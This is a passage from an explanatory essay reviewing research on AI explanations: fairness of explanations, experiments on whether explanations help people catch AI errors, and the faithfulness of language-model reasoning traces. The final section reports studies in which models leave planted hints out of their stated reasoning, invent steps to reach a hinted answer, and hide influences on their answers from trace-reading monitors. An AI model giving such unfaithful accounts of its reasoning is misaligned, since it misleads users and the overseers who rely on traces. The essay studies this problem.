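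| A summary that mentioned none of these | 70% |
| A summary that mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between roughly one in ten and more than two in three is too large to dismiss. The difference occurred even though the researchers had warned everyone that the summaries showed correlations, not causes. When students explained their answers, they mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared.

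The students had a reasonable objection to the model and applied it consistently, but they went wrong because the summaries left out the facts they cared about. Six other students could ask an explanation tool their own questions, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that users do better when they can choose what to ask. The loan officer can't choose, because the screen always shows the same two bars.

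These summaries were also global explanations, since they covered the model's behaviour towards all defendants. Replacing local explanations with global ones therefore doesn't guarantee that users will see bias.

### Explaining proxies and showing group bias

Sonna and Grastien (2025) try to give users the missing information. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, they propose explanations that identify which inputs acted as unjustified proxies in a particular decision. Their method matches people across groups by aptitude, a quality that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership. This is similar to the testing example, where a score of 65 in group B corresponds to 70 in group A.

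This method would address the problem Goyal and colleagues found, since an explanation could show that a university was standing in for gender. The method is demonstrated on examples from a German credit dataset. However, someone has to supply background knowledge about which people are equally able or creditworthy. If the bank already knew that, it could correct much of the bias itself.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed users a chart of an AI's bias between ethnic groups. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole in three conditions: alone, with the AI's advice, and with both the advice and the chart. The researchers report that participants treated ethnic groups and the two sexes significantly more equally with the advice and chart than when they decided alone.

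This sounds like good news for explanations, but the participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each participant's gap and ignored its direction, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column below gives the average gap one would expect from people who had no bias at all and were right 60% of the time, which is about how accurate the participants were:

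| Condition | Decisions per ethnic group | Reported gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | About 27 points |
| AI advice | 8 | 16.7 points | About 19 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 16 | 11.1 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition made no significant difference. But chance alone could produce a similar decline and gaps at least as large as the ones they found, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The bias in the charts came from a random number generator and had nothing to do with the advice, so participants could not have used the charts to correct the AI. A better test would use a real model's biases and give everyone the same number of decisions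 in each condition.

### Whether explanations treat groups equally

Explanations can themselves be unfair. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, so their results are equal, but the explanations differ. With invented numbers, and approval for any score above 0, this might look as follows:

| | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B |
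|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | +3 |
| Debt | −1 | −2 |
| Score | +4 | +1 |

If the explanations are faithful, the model applies a harsher standard to the second applicant, and a little more debt would lead it to reject him but not the first applicant. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this if few applicants were close to the cut-off. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would also miss it.

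Popoola and Sheppard propose a general condition that fair explanations should meet:

P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

The condition requires that people with the same relevant characteristics be equally likely to get any given explanation, whichever group they belong to. Deciding which characteristics are relevant is difficult. If student loans count as relevant, the lender's explanations can satisfy the condition even though its software wrongly refuses people in group B at three times the rate.

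Explanations may also be systematically worse for demographic minorities, as in research that Popoola and Sheppard cite. An overall accuracy figure can hide this difference. If a simple model used to explain the lender's software imitates it with 97% accuracy for a majority that makes up nine-tenths of applicants, and with 77% accuracy for everyone else, the lender can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. The officer would then get the least reliable explanations for the people the software may be most likely to treat unfairly.

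They conclude that post hoc methods are inherently unable to certify that a procedure is fair, because fairness depends on what would happen if someone's group were different, and data can't settle that without assumptions about causes. This seems right about certification, which requires ruling out every way group membership could affect the decision. But explanations can still reveal unfairness. If the bank changes only the sex on an application and the decision changes too, the software has used sex.

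### What auditors can find out

Defenders of explanations can reply that nobody should expect a busy loan officer to detect bias from individual cases. An auditor with the bank's records could use global explanations and group statistics instead.

Global explanations sometimes reveal bias. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) trained a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, on data about COMPAS, the re-arrest tool. Being African American and being under 25 contributed most to a high-risk label. Anyone who could read the weights would see this and probably want to investigate. But the researchers warn that proxies or unrepresentative data could easily go unnoticed. None of the four explanation tools they compared had a feature for examining how protected attributes affected the model, though tools may have improved since.

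Group statistics show bias more directly than explanations do. An auditor who knew which applicants would repay could find the difference between 10% and 30% by counting, without inspecting the software or explaining any of its decisions. Deck and colleagues note that, for this reason, some researchers consider explanations unnecessary in audits. In audits of group fairness, explanations seem more useful for working out what to fix after the statistics have shown a problem.

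Daish and colleagues describe a way to do this, although they didn't use it in their experiment. The auditor shuffles one input at random among the applicants, runs the software again and measures the gap between the groups. Repeating this several times gives an average, and the input's contribution is

original gap − average gap after shuffling.

If shuffling debt cut the gap in wrongful refusals from 20 points to 4, debt would account for 16 points. The auditor could then look at the kinds of debt involved and might discover the student loans. Shuffling, like SHAP, can create unrealistic applicants, so she would need to confirm the result by changing how the software counts student loans and measuring the gap again.

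The auditor's hardest problem is likely to be getting the data. The bank may not record ethnicity, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. She could estimate this from similar applicants who got loans, but if the software has refused most such applicants in group B, she will have few to learn from. The bank could collect more repayment data by approving a small random sample of the people its software would refuse, though some of them will default.

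## Reliability and whether explanations help users spot errors

An auditor who knows which applicants repaid their loans can count how often a lender's software was right. A loan officer deciding whether to accept one of the software's refusals has no such record. Supporters of explanations hope they will help her follow the software when its reasons are good and overrule it when they are bad. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by giving all participants the same AI advice but only some of them an explanation.

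### Why better decisions can hide more mistakes

Some of these experiments find that people decide more accurately when they see explanations, but accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 75% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, so they decide 70 cases correctly and reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers. With explanations, they accept 90% of its right advice and 80% of its wrong advice, so they decide 76 cases correctly but reject only 4 of the wrong answers.

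| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice overridden (out of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Right decisions (out of 100) | 70 | 76 |

The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, so people would make 80 right decisions by accepting all its outputs. With explanations, they make six more right decisions than without them, but they catch only 4 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10.

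The gain also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right in only 60 cases, people with the same acceptance rates would make 65 right decisions without explanations and 62 with them. At these rates, explanations help only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. An officer who doesn't already know how reliable the software is can't tell whether its explanations are improving her decisions.

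Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how to separate accepting more advice from choosing better which advice to accept. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, and accepts a share *a* of it at random, can expect

right decisions = 80 × a + 20 × (1 − a).

In the example, people without explanations accepted 70 pieces of advice, for which the formula gives 62 right decisions. They made 70 right decisions, so their judgement about what to accept added 8. People with explanations accepted 88 pieces, for which the formula gives about 73 right decisions. They made 76, so their judgement added only 3. People with explanations made more right decisions overall because they accepted more advice from an AI that is usually right.

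Users who see explanations can still do no better than chance at judging which AI advice to follow. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which an AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw its explanations followed 86% to 88% of its advice and were right in about 61% of cases, roughly what they would have achieved by choosing at random which advice to follow.

An experiment can't detect this problem if the AI never makes a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would have raised their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications and recommend that others study it.

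The bank employs an officer partly to catch the software's errors, and in this example the explanations make her worse at that. For some purposes, 76 right decisions are still better than 70, but if the bank only wanted more right decisions, it could let the software decide alone and get 80.

### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had mostly tested AI systems far more accurate than their users. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and explanations, while the AI alone did so 87% of the time. The explanations might have improved people's judgement, or just persuaded them to defer to the more accurate AI.

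The study used an AI about as accurate as its users, so that nobody could do well by following it blindly. Each of the 1,626 participants did one of three tasks. Two involved judging whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the third used questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, usually highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

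| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw its main reasons | 88% |

On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. On the beer reviews and law school questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

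Poor explanations were probably not the main cause, since reasons picked out by one of the researchers did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either. The team also showed people evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made them less likely to agree with the AI in those cases but didn't significantly improve their decisions, perhaps because people who doubt an answer still have to work out the right one.

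Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on the AI less after seeing them. Participants found out after every review whether they were right. A loan officer might wait years to find out, so she has less chance to learn this way.

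### Clinicians who saw a biased model's reasons

The participants in that study were members of the public, and experts might read explanations more critically. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone and six with an AI's help, and in three of those six the researchers had deliberately biased the model.

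One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of each X-ray had influenced the AI. For the age-biased model, the maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

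| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The table shows the change from the clinicians' accuracy when working alone, which was 73%. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, which was not a statistically significant difference. The benefit could be somewhat larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, but even that gain would recover less than two-thirds of the loss from the biased models.

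This closely resembles the case of the dermatologist who overrules a system because its heat map misses the lesion. Most of the damage remained even though these clinicians had medical training and the maps revealed the flaw. One reason may be that bones belong in a chest X-ray, so a bright patch over them looks less absurd than one over a ruler. To spot the flaw, a clinician would have to realise that the bones reveal the patient's age and that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

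Other clinical research gives little reason to expect much more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only 8 of 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as highly understandable and trustworthy, but their ratings don't show that they would have caught more errors.

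Some trials that include wrong advice still can't show whether good explanations would expose it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tracked where physicians looked when they received safe or unsafe treatment recommendations with explanations. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians couldn't have used them to tell the two apart. The unsafe advice was also deliberately extreme, and physicians might follow less obvious mistakes more often.

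### What the pooled results show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

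The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings from 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. Effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average score rose by half the typical spread between scores.

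| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI explained itself. But the same result would appear if explanations mainly made people accept more advice from a strong AI, as in the example of 100 cases. Better evidence would be a link between explanations and the person and AI together outperforming whichever of them does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues report such a link for dividing a task between the person and the AI, but not for explanations.

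The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in many ways from those without. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include how the AI performed alone, so most of the studies can't show whether people would have done better by leaving the decision to the AI. The agents that compiled the data may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Most generative systems also explain their outputs in words, which raises the separate question of whether those explanations are true.

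### Why people accept wrong advice with a reason attached

One proposed cause is that people treat any explanation, whatever its content, as a sign of competence. The idea comes partly from a psychology experiment at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed. When she added that she was in a rush, 94% agreed, and when she added only "because I have to make copies", 93% did.

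Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got real ones about calories and nutritional values, and the third got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

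| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are tiny, and choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother did want to lose weight. The empty explanations also had some content, because both kinds of explanation promised that she would get the best result from the recommended meal. The four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

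Other evidence suggests that people don't accept just any reason. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with plausible but bogus explanations than when it came with none. Participants mostly relied on their own intuitions, and people may have firmer intuitions about songs than about calories.

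How an explanation looks can also distort people's view of a system's overall reliability. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had people use an image classifier and then judge how accurate it was. Those who saw explanations that made little sense to a human underestimated its accuracy, even though they had watched it work. A loan officer might judge software by how closely its reasons resemble her own, and so give up on a good system or keep using a bad one.

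Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. If the officer reads "refuse: three missed payments" before opening the file, she may look for further reasons to refuse and skim over the applicant's recent pay rise. In the apartment experiments with readable models, seeing the model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting a large error if they had made their own estimates first.

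Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, think researchers have concentrated on building trust and neglected distrust. They draw on psychologists who treat the two as separate attitudes, so someone can have a lot of both. A doctor might expect a tool to be useful and still watch for ways it could cause harm. Combining trust and distrust like this seems a better aim than a medium level of trust, but Visser and colleagues admit that the idea has had little empirical testing.

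### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often without realising it. If so, an explanation will make no difference when checking it takes as long as doing the task.

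Suppose the lender's software is wrong about one applicant in 20, and the officer needs 10 minutes to check a case properly. She will spend 200 minutes, on average, for every error she finds. If an explanation cuts each check to 2 minutes, she will spend 40. But if the software improves until it is wrong only once in 200 cases, she will spend 400 minutes per error even with the explanation. Users therefore have less reason to check an AI as it gets better, though its remaining errors may be just as serious.

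Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory with 731 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on how often people accepted wrong exits |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route in a small or medium maze | No clear difference from no explanation |
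| Highlighted route in a large maze | Fell |
| Route written out as "left, up, right…" | No different from no explanation |
| Route that turned blue after crossing a wall | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Fell |

These results fit the theory well. A highlighted route saves a lot of work in a large maze and almost none in a small one, while a list of directions is tedious to follow in any maze. Highlighted routes also made people more accurate in the large mazes. This is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations always make people less critical.

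The result with the blue route is weaker than it looks. Only 15 people saw the route, and a real system that can detect when its route has crossed a wall could look for another route without needing a person to notice the error.

Another approach is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. In earlier research that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures led people to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. Making advice easier to check seems more promising than making it harder to get, because it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

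### Explanations that let users verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes as a general rule that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld applied this rule to 29 comparisons from earlier studies, asking whether people and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

| | Explanation allows verification | Explanation doesn't allow it |
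|---|---|---|
| Beat both, apparently thanks to explanations | 5 | 0 |
| Beat both, but also did so without explanations | 0 | 3 |
| Didn't beat both | 0 | 21 |

The pattern has no exceptions, which is a reason for some caution because Fok and Weld already had the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The rule would be more convincing if other people sorted the explanations before running the experiments.

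The same kind of explanation can help users check an AI's answer in one task and fail to in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia that says so, a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is negative.

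Verification can even make a poor AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that identifies images is right only 10% of the time, but its users can always tell when it is. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept those answers and work out the rest herself, so her accuracy would rise to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

If an AI shows a valid route through a maze, users can confirm that the exit it leads to can be reached. If the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way to that exit. A valid route also doesn't show that the exit is the nearest one. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to every exit to check that.

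Attributions such as SHAP values and heat maps rarely let users verify an answer. At best, they reveal that the AI had a bad reason for it. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because an AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one, as with the 100 lesions. Even a user who correctly rejects an answer still has to solve the problem herself, so she has saved no time.

The loan officer's task is about as hard to verify as any, because nothing in an applicant's file can confirm that he would later default. An explanation may still help her catch an error in his records, but not a bad prediction based on correct data.

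If Fok and Weld are right, the most useful explanations may show very little about the system. They argue that for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful. An encyclopedia sentence giving Einstein's birthplace, for example, confirms the AI's answer even if the AI found it in some other way. The reader can accept this answer without trusting the AI, but she has learned almost nothing about how well it will answer questions she can't check.

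### Whether more reliance is appropriate reliance

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, on which people should follow right advice and override wrong advice. Suppose a loan officer has two applicants with identical files, and the software predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer should have followed the advice for the first and overridden it for the second, though she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld suggest that reliance is appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it is likely to do better than she would.

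This definition is fairer to the officer, but it requires her to know how her own accuracy compares with the software's. It also makes it easy to count extra reliance on an accurate AI as a success, even if she no longer notices any of its mistakes. Both definitions are useful if researchers state which one they mean.

The difference matters for a recent experiment on counterfactual explanations. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people recruited online to estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and a second group also saw SHAP values. A third group saw a single counterfactual, for example that the AI would have predicted 50,000 less if the house had 100 square metres of living space instead of 120. A fourth group saw counterfactuals given as ranges, such as 95 to 105 square metres.

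After 40 practice houses, participants chose for each of 30 more whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the AI. People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations, but only when they could see all ten facts about the house. When participants could see only seven facts, every group chose the AI most of the time, and the ranges made no significant difference. SHAP values and single counterfactuals had no significant effect in either case.

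The added reliance was probably sensible on average. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they chose the AI, so by Fok and Weld's definition most of them should have chosen it more often. People who saw ranges also made better price estimates in the first part of the experiment, when they could see the AI's prediction.

There is much less evidence that people had learned when to rely on the AI. In the second part of the experiment, they had to guess what it would predict for a new house. Those who had seen ranges did no better than the others, even though they trusted the AI more. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, although the paper describes ranges as clearly superior.

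Everyone also used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted a bad one just as much. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether the trust was warranted would require varying the model's accuracy. For example, half of the participants could get a model that badly misprices old houses, with faithful ranges for its predictions. If the ranges work as hoped, people who see them should stop relying on that model for old houses sooner than people who don't, and keep using it for new ones.

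## Language models that explain themselves in words

The AI that estimated those Dutch house prices could not explain its estimates, so the researchers had to calculate explanations separately. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write its own explanations. Suppose the bank's loan officer uses a chatbot that reads an applicant's file and recommends a refusal. She can ask why, ask for a simpler explanation, or ask whether the missed payments mattered, and get a fluent reply within seconds each time.

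A language model's written explanation is easier to read than a bar chart from LIME or SHAP. Those methods run a model on altered inputs and summarise the results, whereas a language model explains an answer by generating more text in the same way as it generated the answer. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against the computation behind the answer, so the explanation can be wrong about the applicant, the model, or both.

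### Traces, summaries and justifications

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model generates before its answer. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, the model might first work out in the trace that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the trace can affect the answer, and writing out the steps often makes answers more accurate.

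Many users never see a model's reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. A summary can leave out a step that mattered, and the user has no way to notice.

If the officer asks the chatbot why it gave an answer, it writes its justification after the answer, so the justification cannot have affected it. For example, researchers who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns, such as what "something near 36" plus "something near 60" comes to. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how an explanation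 can be plausible, and correct as arithmetic, but omit what the model did.

A trace and a later justification can also conflict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's trace, for instance that it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The paper reports that such insertions strongly affected the answers but the models did not disclose this influence. An officer who saw only the justification would miss a reason in the trace.

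### How often the stated reasons leave out the real one

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful trace:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step would affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the stated steps and not from something else.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

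The last requirement seems out of place, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues partly concede this, but unsound steps can be a sign that something is missing. In one of their examples, a trace gives a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm without explanation and reaches the right perimeter. The model must have got the 13 from somewhere other than the written steps.

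Most researchers measure completeness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace would mention it. In 2025 research that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model given a trigonometry problem and the hint "4" worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

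Newer models have done better on this test. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run:

| Model | Traces that mentioned the hint, when it had changed the answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% |

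The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the hints used and on how strictly the judge, usually another AI model, decides whether a trace mentions them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier research and 75% here. A second scoring method in *Lie to Me* raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's score to 97.6% but lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%.

The test may also wrongly count some traces as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look again at option C and find a good argument for it. If that argument determines the answer, the trace is incomplete but not false. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

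Hints also differ from most of what influences a chatbot in use. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about what someone would prefer. All 15 were more likely to follow a preference without mentioning it when it came through a tool, such as a document search, than when the user stated it. Preferences that were only implied mostly had the same effect. If the bank's chatbot retrieves a memo suggesting that a manager wants fewer loans approved, the memo might affect its advice without appearing in the reasons it gives. Two AI judges scored the reasoning traces and may have detected some ways of mentioning a preference more easily than others.

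In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of model behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software searches ordinary conversations for odd behaviour, edits the prompt, and runs the model many times to see whether the behaviour goes away. In one case, the model Gemma misread a line of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11, usually claiming that the range was 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

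Gemma ran without a trace in that case. When the researchers tested models that do produce traces, they found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict from the trace, and that some traces were unfaithful. They also trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. This worked substantially better than asking models without that training, even on new kinds of prompts, whereas training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. It is therefore better to ask a chatbot for a narrow claim, such as "without the third missed payment I would have recommended approval", than for a general account of its reasons. The officer can test the narrow claim by removing the payment and asking again.

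Traces may affect the answer more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into traces and finds that whether they carry through to the answer depends on how difficult the task is. A model that can answer an easy question immediately has little need of its written steps, but it may have to use them for a long calculation.

Developers are more positive about their own models. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the "verbalized reasoning" of Claude Opus 4.8 was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Reasoning that matches behavior is useful for monitoring, because someone who reads a plan to delete files in a trace can learn of it before the model deletes them. But a trace can predict a model's next action without including everything that caused that action. Outsiders also can't easily check developers' claims when a company publishes only summaries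 of the reasoning, which is why so much independent research uses open-weight models.

Many researchers rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the trace being faithful.

Even a perfectly faithful trace might not help a user decide whether to accept an answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. A trace can accurately describe mistaken reasoning, or leave out how the model reached a correct answer. Researchers therefore have to test on people, separately from faithfulness, whether the text helps them spot wrong answers.

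### An experiment with five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that they could understand but probably not solve, taken from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their basic pay.

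The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace written by GPT-4o-mini. The last two groups saw arguments that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

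The main measure was "false trust", the share of the answers a person accepted that were actually wrong.

| What people saw | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
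| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues describe traces and one-sided arguments in their abstract as "persuasive but not informative", and write in their introduction that these significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their table, however, people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust. Palod and colleagues suggest that this group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the other groups came from the same population, so if they did better, the explanations may have helped.

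The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's figures differ slightly from one table to another, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Half of the answers were wrong, so one can also calculate the share of wrong answers accepted as

100 − (2 × accuracy − share of right answers accepted).

With the figures from the paper's accuracy table, this gives about 53% for the answer alone, 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument clearly looks worse than no explanation for helping people catch errors, and the difference is just 4 or 5 points.

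Arguments for and against have the best results overall, but the paper overstates their advantage. It describes them as the only explanations that led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. In the table, the summary did both too, and people were as accurate with the trace as with the arguments. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, who resemble most users of an expert system, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace (58.9%) than with the arguments (56.7%).

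The sample is also too small to rank the conditions, since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If showing arguments on both sides made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 7 points in either direction nearly a third of the time. There is better evidence that people who saw the trace accepted more right answers, but with so many comparisons, one or two would probably look impressive by luck.

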